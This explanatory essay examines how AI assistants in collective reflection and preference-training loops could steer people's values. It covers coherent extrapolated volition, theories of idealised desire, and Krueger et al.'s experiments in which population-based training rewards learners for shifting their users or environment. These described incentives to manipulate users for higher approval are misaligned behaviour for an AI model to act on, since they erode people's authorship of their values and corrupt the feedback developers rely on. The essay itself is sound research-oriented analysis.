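# How AI help with collective reflection could steer the conclusions people reach

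## What is AI-assisted collective reflection, and what could go wrong with it?

Collective reflection is a process in which a group examines its values and reasons to reach conclusions it would stand by. A small example is a citizens' assembly on assisted dying, where a hundred or so people hear experts, argue over several weekends and vote. Some researchers would like AI systems to help on a much larger scale, so that a community, or humanity as a whole, could work out what it would want after careful thought. Engineers would then build machines that pursue the answer. An assistant here is any AI system that informs the people who reflect, questions them, summarises for them, mediates between them or models them.

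An AI assistant may change the values it is supposed to help people find. If developers then train its successors on the changed values, those successors can push people's values further in the same direction.

### Why ask what people would want

People's stated wishes can be a poor guide to what they want. The standard illustration comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A respects Fred's decision but not his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

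Someone deciding what goals to give a very powerful AI lacks far more than the one fact Fred is missing, and some of the moral questions involved have not yet occurred to anyone. Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should start by estimating humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): roughly, what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI would act only where the estimate was sound, and Yudkowsky named several ways it might not be. People's extrapolated wishes might be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict themselves ("muddle"), or lie so far from present views that nobody today could follow the explanation ("distance"). A firm wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference of 60%, so coherence is not the same as a majority vote. He also wanted the AI to need much stronger agreement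 before doing something specific than before holding back.

Nick Tarleton (2010), in a report also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that programmers who wrote a particular moral theory into a machine would immediately run into philosophical and ethical difficulties, and that a system for discovering what people would want on reflection is a better target. Two serious objections, listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, are that such a system would be hard to build and that human values may never converge. The wiki adds that Yudkowsky considered his 2004 text obsolete almost immediately, because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a picture of a good world to live in.

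A further weakness, which matters more for assisted reflection, is that the procedure that does the extrapolating also helps determine the result. A procedure can be called an extrapolation of Fred's volition without being one. Yudkowsky's example is a program that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving leaves. He also warned that a person helping a friend should extrapolate no further than the friend would readily agree to, since people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He thought that superhuman machines called for different precautions.

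Unlike CEV, which gives most of the reflecting to a machine, the "long reflection" leaves it to people and gives them time. The philosopher Toby Ord used the name in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes at its start. He writes that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it can take its time to consider what it truly desires. William MacAskill, another philosopher, had discussed the idea earlier in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), which treats spending 10,000 years on reflection as trivial. Other estimates in *What is the "long reflection"?* range from centuries to millions of years. Ord and MacAskill both worry that humanity will otherwise commit itself to something irreversible, such as arranging the resources of the universe to suit its current values, before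 it knows what is worth having.

Neither philosopher's argument depends on AI. But a civilisation that had reached such safety would very probably have capable AI systems, and good reason to consult them if doing so could shorten millennia of argument. The long reflection, if it ever happens, therefore seems likely to involve AI.

### A version that someone could build

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a much nearer-term proposal. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) distinguishes fitting an AI to one person's preferences from fitting it to a group's. He points out that technology companies mostly settle the group questions themselves. OpenAI's staff, for example, wrote the content policy and trained the models to follow it. He would rather use mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and decide. But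 a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot faces millions of value-laden choices.

Leike proposes using a language model to simulate human deliberation. Developers would collect contested questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to a politically sensitive request. They would pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to gather information and answer factual queries, and would record the whole exchange. Developers would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. When a new question came up, copies of the model with different backgrounds would debate it, and a vote or a negotiated compromise would produce the answer. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT reply that lets a user object to it and start a simulated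 panel. He estimates that a dollar would pay for tens of hours of simulated discussion. He describes the method as a cheap approximation to democratic bodies, which would still make the important decisions, and as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

An AI assistant can play several roles in collective reflection, and each gives it a different kind of influence. When it informs people, it chooses which facts to present and in what order. Leike asks for briefings in the style of Wikipedia, as neutral as possible and open about scientific uncertainty. When it questions people, it decides which of their beliefs to challenge. Sophie Bridgers, who researches human oversight of AI, hopes this kind of help could counter biases and draw out the logical consequences of what people have said, so that developers don't have to rely on snap judgements. When the assistant summarises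 a discussion, it decides which remarks to keep. When it mediates, it drafts the compromise that everyone then debates. When it simulates absent participants, it supplies opinions for people who aren't there to correct it.

There are still good reasons to want AI's help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a trade-off between polls, which reach many people but leave no room for discussion, and citizens' assemblies, which allow proper discussion but take a lot of time. The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that AI can make it easier for people to take part without replacing human choice with machine judgement. It also counts sycophancy (flattering people's existing views), bias from training and over-reliance among the problems still to solve.

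Leike identifies the central difficulty, which is how an assistant can help people start thinking about an unfamiliar subject without influencing the conclusions they reach. They may not even know which questions to ask. Education and practice in critical thinking also tend to change people's values, so an assistant that makes people better at deliberating may also change what they value. Leike leaves this unsolved. He would check robustness by rerunning the simulated debate with panellists of different backgrounds, which would reveal a badly chosen panel but not a slant that the original assistant had given to everyone on the recordings.

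### Preference training and the loop

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. The next step is preference training, in which developers ask people to rate or compare samples of the model's output. Since people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Accuracy and good influence raise the score only to the extent that raters notice and reward them.

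DeepMind's system for drafting consensus statements illustrates how AI-assisted collective reflection can work. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, participants rated draft statements on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food, and DeepMind trained the language model on the drafts they rated highly. It also trained a reward model to predict each person's preferences. Once trained, the system wrote 16 candidate statements and chose the one with the highest predicted average approval.

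If developers apply preference training to people who have been reflecting with an assistant's help, they create a loop:

1. The assistant takes part in a group's reflection.
2. Some participants' views move.
3. The organisers record the moved views, as votes, ratings or transcripts, and treat them as what the group wants.
4. Developers train the next assistant on that record, and it takes part in the next round.

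Leike's plan contains all four steps, because he would repeat the recording and training whenever humanity's moral views change. He intends this to keep the simulation in line with living people rather than ahead of them. But each new set of recordings would come from people whom an earlier assistant may have influenced.

The last two steps have already been tried. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment that gathered principles from a public through online deliberation and fine-tuned a language model on them, the first such model as far as its developers knew. The paper treats a public's preferences as hidden and open to dispute, and it requires developers to define the relevant public explicitly. If an assistant trained in one round helped with the next round's deliberation, it could influence the principles used to train its successor.

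When a view is recorded, its history is lost. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering captures what someone chose but not why. The data look the same whether a person puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and a choice that someone else engineered counts as much as a considered one. The data also don't show whether a preference is induced, meaning that the person holds it because of the system that later learns from it.

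Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe the same loop in everyday chatbot use. They distinguish it from model collapse, in which models lose information by training repeatedly on machine-written text. Developers can fight model collapse by filtering out such text or commissioning new material from people. These measures don't stop the loop, because the people who write the new material have also been talking to chatbots. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies of people who hand decisions to AI measure willingness to do so or self-reported use, and that the full loop, in which AI-shaped behaviour trains the next model, remains unstudied.

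### How a well-meaning assistant could do harm

This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, made this point in his 2018 post "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can craft "adversarial examples" that make them fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs that make their judgement fail. If people asked it for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

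The other problem Dai considered neglected was deliberate corruption of people's values, where he thought the attacker had the advantage. A manipulator can easily check whether the target has accepted the new value, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a good test for that.

In the discussion that followed, one researcher thought the analogy was weaker than it looked because people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a question is beyond their competence. Dai granted that gut feeling and explicit reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, and a check that works against human persuaders may fail against a stronger optimiser. Both sides argued from analogy and examples, without measurements.

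"Corruption" can mean at least three things. An assistant *shapes* people's values when contact with it changes those values. Suppose a member of an assembly on farming asks how battery hens live, gets an accurate answer, and begins to care about animal welfare. Most people would call that learning. Even CEV allows for this kind of influence, since Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who someone would become alone in a padded cell.

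*Homogenisation* is a loss of variety across a population. If fifty towns held assemblies on land use with the same assistant, and its briefings always opened with the cost of housing, people in different towns could come to weigh the question in much the same way. This could happen even if nobody lied to them and the average opinion nationally stayed the same.

*Manipulation* works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. For example, an undecided member might vote for a plan because she reads in the assistant's summary that most of her neighbours already support it, when they don't. Manipulation can also drive factions further apart, if the assistant tells each one a different falsehood. Even an honest assistant can homogenise people's views.

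### An assembly of one hundred

Arithmetic shows how approval can reward a change of mind. Suppose that 100 assembly members, reflecting without an assistant, would split 60 for conclusion X and 40 for conclusion Y. That split is the baseline, the comparison against which to measure any influence. Now add an assistant. Members who hold X approve of its work at a rate of 0.6, and members who hold Y at 0.9. The cause may be quite dull; perhaps the case for Y is easier to summarise. If nobody changes sides, mean approval is

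(60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.72.

Suppose instead that the assistant moves 30 members from X to Y, and that they then rate its work as other Y-holders do:

(30 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.81.

The work is no better, since holders of each view approve of it exactly as much as before. Yet the score has risen by 0.09, and a 60–40 majority for X has become a 70–30 majority for Y. This is steering, whether or not anyone intended it, because the assistant has moved people's conclusions away from the ones the baseline would have produced. To raise the score by the same amount through better work, without changing anyone's view, the assistant would have to lift approval among the 60 X-holders from 0.6 to 0.75. Each person who switches from X to Y adds 0.003 to the score, which peaks at 0.9 when nobody holds X.

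A developer who trains on mean approval cannot tell the two routes apart. The developer also cannot tell from the score how the 30 came to change their minds, since a sound argument for Y and a lie would both produce 0.81. Whether training would lead a system to exploit this is a separate question. Researchers study it under the name "auto-induced distributional shift", which means a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system itself.

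The result also depends on the choice of average. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes that answers on controversial topics should aim for "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side find that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side approves. The assistant falls short of that standard both before and after the 30 members move, with the same gap of 0.3 between the camps, so it neither gains nor loses by converting them.

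## What separates discovering a conclusion from being steered to one?

The 60–40 split in that assembly was only a baseline. The arithmetic doesn't show that 60–40 was the right answer, or that the 30 members who switched to Y were worse off afterwards. They may have been wrong and then learned something. Anyone who objects to what the assistant did has to explain how it harmed those members, and that depends on what the assembly was looking for.

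### What an assembly might be looking for

The assembly might be looking for a moral truth. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If keeping hens in battery cages is wrong, it was wrong before the assembly met and would stay wrong even if all 100 members voted for it. On this view, steering does harm only if it makes members' conclusions less accurate. If the assistant moved members towards the truth, they gained, even if it did so through an accident of presentation. But no instrument can measure moral truth, so organisers who want to know which way the assistant moved people have to look at how well the members reasoned. In practice, then, a realist also ends up caring about the process.

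Or the members might be trying to find out what they themselves would want if they saw things more clearly. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines a related view, "idealizing subjectivism", which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts. The "because" means that her idealised attitudes create the value rather than merely detect it. Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity. If idealizing subjectivism is right, steering makes the conclusion less faithful to the person, because the assistant gives her someone else's answer.

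A third possibility is that no answer exists until the group creates one by reflecting. A town naming a new bridge has no correct name to discover, but residents could still complain if the clerk who collected the suggestions had thrown half of them away. On this open account, steering damages fairness (whether everyone's reasons were heard on equal terms) and authorship (whether the conclusion is the members' own work).

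The idealising account needs the closest look, because proposals to extrapolate what people would want rely on it most heavily.

### The ideal adviser and its critics

Many philosophers have tied what is good for a person to what she wants. Since people can be ill-informed, these philosophers usually look to what she would want if she were well informed. According to Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, this approach is attractive because it makes a person's good depend on something in the person, which helps explain why people care about their own good.

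*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how the requirements for being fully informed grew. Knowing facts about the thing desired was not enough, so philosophers added facts about the alternatives, the capacity to understand them, experience of every life open to the person, and skill in choosing means to ends. Someone who met all these conditions might be very unlike their actual self. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self might have learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, but we would learn little from that about what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton addressed this problem by making the informed self an adviser who considers the actual person's situation and forms a view about what that person should want.

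Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) begins with choices, such as between a secular and a religious life, where what we come to value depends on which option we take. Rosati objected, as the philosopher David Sobel had a year earlier, that nobody could occupy the adviser's position. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know how each feels from the inside, and so take up conflicting points of view at once.

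Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains why choosing between lives differs from choosing an ice cream. Trying liquorice leaves your tastes as they were. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" each take a certain sort of person to appreciate, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, and he doubts she has proved one impossible. He also points out that a more modest standard, on which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing, would escape the objection. This standard is also closer to what an AI assistant could help someone reach.

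Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser can understand how this feels to the friends only if it has empathy, which she may lack. She may then care no more about its advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order. But Shemmer reports that Rosati thought the adviser could have authority without being the same person, as long as its standpoint addressed the concerns that led us to seek a wider view.

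Shemmer worries that the adviser needs some rule for turning what it wants into advice. Requiring it to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. He imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, but that person has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore proposes, as a minimum condition, that someone the person reasonably trusts must be able, at least in principle, to see why the advice makes sense, or else it is an imposition. This condition seems sensible for an AI assistant too, even one that knows much more than the people it helps.

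David Enoch asked, more basically, what entitles anyone who rejects independent moral truth to idealise desires at all ("Why Idealize?", 2005). Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument, which compares improving desires to changing a watch's battery. We change the battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we would have no reason, or at least not this one, to change the battery. Likewise, improving a person's desires makes sense if they track a value that exists independently of them, but the idealiser denies that there is such a value. Enoch concludes that such theorists get plainly wrong answers about what is good for people if they rely on actual desires, and lack a reason for idealising that fits their own view if they rely on idealised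 ones.

Sobel replies that information shows people what their options are really like. Someone testing which ice cream you like best would have you cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps give you an accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like, without assuming that one flavour is best independently of your liking it. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute idealisers who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value.

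Sobel's reply works well for mistakes about the options, but Carlsmith argues that idealisers want much more than to correct such mistakes. If Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and the "puppy" is an unconscious robot, he can correct his mistake by learning that fact. But Giovanni believes that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy the suit instead of donating to save a distant child, and that the two cases are morally the same. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and no further fact about suits or children determines which.

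Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips sits in a known place in its program. Engineers could make Clippy much cleverer and check that the goal had stayed the same. People's values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, so nobody can hold the values constant while improving everything else. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This being explains that this is something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his successor has seen something precious or gone wrong.

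It is hard to say what would make one idealising procedure the right one. Someone with full information would still have to decide how to weigh elegant principles against stubborn intuitions. A person's own views about how to reflect may conflict, and if those views determine which method is right, she can never discover that she chose a bad one. Appealing to what she would choose once idealised is circular, like using the best voting system to pick a voting system. More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

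He still thinks some choices would be mistakes. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by his own standards. It makes sense to defer to the idealised versions when they agree. If they disagree, he thinks the person has to choose, treating them as advisers whose advice isn't binding.

The same distinction applies to an assistant. If it hides from Alfred that his puppy is a robot, it betrays him on any version of the idealising account, but if it settles which of Giovanni's beliefs survives, it has helped make the answer. So the idealising account tends to turn into the open one for hard questions, which are the ones people would most want help with.

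### How order can produce two stable conclusions

Sobel's ice-cream testers vary the order of the flavours so that, for instance, leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can assume the taster's preferences don't change during the test. People reflecting on their values may not have such settled preferences.

Suppose Ruth belongs to an assembly advising a hospital on who should receive donated kidneys. She starts undecided, at 0. Argument P, for choosing the patients who would gain the most years of life, has a strength of +2. Argument Q, for choosing those who have waited longest, has a strength of −2. Both rest on true statements. Ruth gives an argument full weight if she is undecided or already leans its way, and half weight if she leans the other way, because by then she has accepted a principle she can use to answer it.

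- If she hears P first, she moves to +2, and Q then brings her back only to +1. She favours the most-years rule.
- If she hears Q first, she moves to −2, and P then brings her back only to −1. She favours the longest-wait rule.

Both conclusions are stable, because more reflection makes Ruth surer of whichever one she reached first. If she goes over the two arguments again from +1, in either order, she ends at +2, and each further review adds another point. If she starts from −1, each review subtracts a point in the same way.

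If the halving were removed as a bias, Ruth would end at 0 whichever argument she heard first, so the order would no longer matter, but she would also have no conclusion. It isn't obvious that the halving is a mistake, since people do judge new arguments in the light of what they have already accepted. Philosophers call it "reflective equilibrium" when someone has adjusted their principles and particular judgments until they fit, but they haven't agreed on how much weight each should get. Carlsmith asks what counts as a bias about values if there is no independent truth about them. Even with full information, two people who learned everything in different orders could still reach different conclusions. He finds the same contingency in ordinary life, where someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians.

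Suppose an assistant writes the briefings for 100 members just like Ruth. If it chooses at random which argument each member reads first, about 50 will end up favouring each rule. If it always opens with P, all 100 will favour the most-years rule, even though every statement is true and every member has heard both sides. The numbers are invented, and real assemblies contain people with firm views and different habits of thought, but a much weaker effect could still decide a close vote.

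For a realist, at most one of the two rules is right, and the fixed order has led the whole assembly to the same rule, whether or not it is the right one. On the idealising account, neither version of Ruth is better informed, so it's hard to say which one an idealised Ruth would resemble. On the open account, whoever chose the order partly determined the conclusion. The assistant can't avoid this by staying neutral, because one argument has to come first. But it can randomise the order or warn Ruth beforehand that the order may matter.

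### Four tests of legitimate influence

The most familiar test is whether the influence gave someone reasons or bypassed her judgement. The assistant in the earlier example would fail it, because it falsely told an undecided member that most of her neighbours supported a plan. Carlsmith considers sharpening the test by asking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, including that two plus two is five, then his success in convincing you is no evidence that his message is true.

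But this sharper version rules out too much. People grow attached to their home towns, and would have grown attached to others had they been born elsewhere, yet few would call that brainwashing. The test also lets doubtful cases through. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and it changes readers through its content. An altruist who knows it would convert her can't use this test to tell whether reading it would educate or corrupt her. Ruth's briefing passes easily, since it consists entirely of reasons.

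Another test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. This works for an assembly member who was irritated when someone told her how battery hens live but is grateful a year later. It fails when the influence also produced the endorsement. Carlsmith gives the extreme example that someone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had shown you what really matters.

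People's wants can also change without anyone manipulating them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. If an assistant's briefings leave out an option because it looks impractical, the group's members may come to believe sincerely that they never wanted it. Asking whether they are satisfied would then not reveal the problem.

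Elster suggested telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when the option becomes available. If somebody lowers the branch and the fox eats happily, the grapes were never sour to him. This test is better than asking people whether they endorse their preference, and organisers could use it by offering the missing option again. It wouldn't detect what happened to Ruth, because no option was missing and going over both arguments again makes her surer of her view.

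Since it is so easy to get someone's endorsement afterwards, one might look at what the person wanted beforehand. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose respecting meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender system that gradually taught him to enjoy them would change his preferences in a way he welcomes. They argue that analysing causes alone could not distinguish this from manipulation, because the system causes the change in both cases.

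They also point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Most people are happy for their preferences to change as they gain knowledge or experience, but unhappy for an outsider to change them without permission. A system that could predict its effect on a user might therefore ask first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This test is more likely than the others to work in Ruth's case. If asked in advance, she would probably say that she didn't want the order of the agenda to decide her view.

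Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could evade the test by changing the meta-preferences first, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness can change that wish too.

The test can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose a farmer's family taught him that concern for animals is weakness, and he wishes he cared less about them. If he asks the assistant how hens live, an honest answer would make him care more, against his prior meta-preference, so the test counts against telling him the truth. It's also unclear why his wish about the feeling should outrank the feeling. Carlsmith raises this problem about a woman who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes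 she didn't. Most of us side with her wish, but both are desires, and one being about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority.

Nora Ammann argues in *Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable, and in her next post she asks what makes a change in them legitimate. She wants an answer that doesn't depend on whether the new values are good, because the person's standards for judging that may have changed too. In her example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but in Ammann's view the cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

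Her third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Finley never went looking for jazz, the company's revenue shaped the recommendations, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley, and Ammann treats the case as partly legitimate. Much of the influence AI assistants have will probably be partly legitimate too. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the series these posts belong to, also includes a duty for AI systems not to block legitimate change. An assistant would fail that duty if it tried to keep people's values unchanged by refusing to tell anyone about hens.

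Requiring that people be able to stop is sometimes too strict. A smoker who wants to lose her craving may ask friends not to let her back out for a month, and few people would think the result illegitimate. When a reader raised a similar difficulty with Ammann, comparing such changes to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway, she acknowledged that the objection had merit. She accepts that her criterion would probably forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she keeps it because she expects that giving it up would lead to worse results.

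The condition can also be too lenient. Ruth joined the assembly freely, could have left at any point, and could have asked to hear Q first. But she had no reason to ask, because nothing in her experience suggested that the order mattered. To find out whether it did, she or the organisers would have to compare her with members who heard the same arguments in the opposite order.

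## How can a learning system gain by changing the people it learns from?

The order of Ruth's briefing can sway her even if nobody chose it. Suppose members who favour the most-years rule also tend to give briefings higher ratings. An assistant that always opened with argument P would then score better than one that shuffled the arguments, and a developer who trained on the ratings might end up with the P-first assistant without noticing. Whether that would happen depends on details of the training method that have no obvious connection to anyone's values.

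In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike looked for the details that matter. Leike later proposed the simulated panels.

### Two ways to predict a click

The main example is a recommender system whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its score rises if it gets better at predicting or if its users become easier to predict. The system can make users easier to predict through auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in the data that the system itself causes. By contrast, if engineers train a crash-prediction system on summer data and winter then brings snow, the data change for a reason outside the system.

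A recommender can alter its data by changing who its users are. If a news site promotes inflammatory stories, moderate readers may leave while readers with extreme views stay. The remaining audience may be more predictable even though nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this change in the mix of users covariate shift. In concept shift, the same user's interests change. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people more inclined to believe it, which presumably makes them more interested in such stories later. In an assembly, covariate shift would mean members who disliked the assistant dropped out, and concept shift would mean Ruth changed her view. Both could raise average approval, so organisers would need to check who had stopped attending before concluding that anyone had been persuaded.

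Krueger and colleagues don't call every such shift bad. For example, people want a collision-warning system to make its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid the crash. The researchers also don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. They often prefer removing a system's incentive to change preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them.

In the click example, they object to how the system achieves accuracy. The designers wanted accuracy to come from better predictions, but they specified only accuracy. The same gap between what developers want and what they specify can arise wherever they train on human feedback.

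An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if a system with unlimited capacity and experience would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels under the training method, and *hidden* if it would not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the assembly of one hundred, an incentive to convert X-holders was present, because each conversion raised mean approval. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether it was hidden. Watching the trained assistant might not settle this either, because an assistant that converts nobody may lack the skill, and a more capable successor might have it.

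### A learner that should defect

To get around that problem, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
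|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting scores 1/2 more than cooperating now but lowers the score at the next step by 1, because it puts the learner in the upper row. Steady cooperation therefore scores 0 per step, and steady defection scores −1/2. Despite its name, cooperation is the behavior that fails the test, because here it stands for changing the environment now to score better later, as a recommender might do by cultivating a predictable audience.

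The researchers set the learner's discount rate, the weight it gives to future rewards, to zero. A learner that ignores the future should defect, and with ordinary training this one almost always did.

They then added an outer training loop called population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, the outer loop ranks them by their latest reward and overwrites the bottom 20% with copies from the top 20%. Suppose one learner cooperates most of the time while the rest defect. Its own training pushes it towards defection, but if it is still earning about 0 at the next ranking while the others earn about −1/2, the outer loop copies it. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though no individual learner gave any weight to the future and the rewards were unchanged. Larger populations were more likely to contain an unusual cooperator,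 and shorter intervals between rankings gave the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Cooperation appeared even when the ranking came after every step, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspect that correlation also plays a part. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation and higher rewards tend to occur together. They tested this with one learner and no outer loop, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward from each action. Because the learner mostly repeated its last action, it was largely comparing the reward for repeated defection (−1/2) with the reward for repeated cooperation (0). In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time. The researchers had to arrange favourable starting conditions, and without them it always defected. Still, the runs show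 that setting one number to zero isn't always enough to make a learner short-sighted.

In a companion test, the system had to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made later predictions easier. Ordinary training passed this test as well, but population-based training with large populations often failed it.

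The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy, which ranks higher as a result, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperators. In both unit tests, learners with context swapping behaved close to how they do under ordinary training. However, with small populations and very frequent rankings, they still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

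### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in that type of article always rises a little. The researchers ran 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners.

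With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and users' interests ended up further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience.

The researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy, because faster drift might be a harmless side effect of better recommenders showing people more of what they like. Below 60% accuracy, the outer loop was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Above 60%, it was associated with more, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a test on a weak system could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

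Context swapping failed here because the copies of the site began with identical audiences that then drifted apart, so a good recommendation on one site might be a poor one on another. Swapping mostly hampered learning when there was no outer loop, and did little to reduce drift when there was one. The researchers hadn't thought it suitable for this setting and ran it for completeness. Rotating assistants among assemblies in different towns could lead to the same problem.

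The researchers assumed the drift by writing a rule that seeing an article raises interest in its topic, and they describe the environment as "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests did. The simulation shows how a training method could increase drift, but finding out how often real recommenders change people would require evidence from real platforms.

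### Where retraining settles

A system influences people even if it never exploits that influence, and its developers will retrain it on the results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked where such retraining leads. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

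The theory's example is a biased coin, but the same mathematics works for a news site with two groups of readers. Without the site's influence, regular readers would click on local stories 70% of the time and occasional readers 30%. The site displays a story more prominently to people it expects to click. Each percentage point by which its prediction exceeds 50% raises the true click rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

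The site starts by predicting that regular readers will click 70% of the time. Once it acts on that prediction, they click 74% of the time. It retrains and predicts 74%, and they click 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the click rate both settle at 75% for regular readers and, by symmetry, at 25% for occasional readers. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. The model fits the data it helped produce, so retraining doesn't change it.

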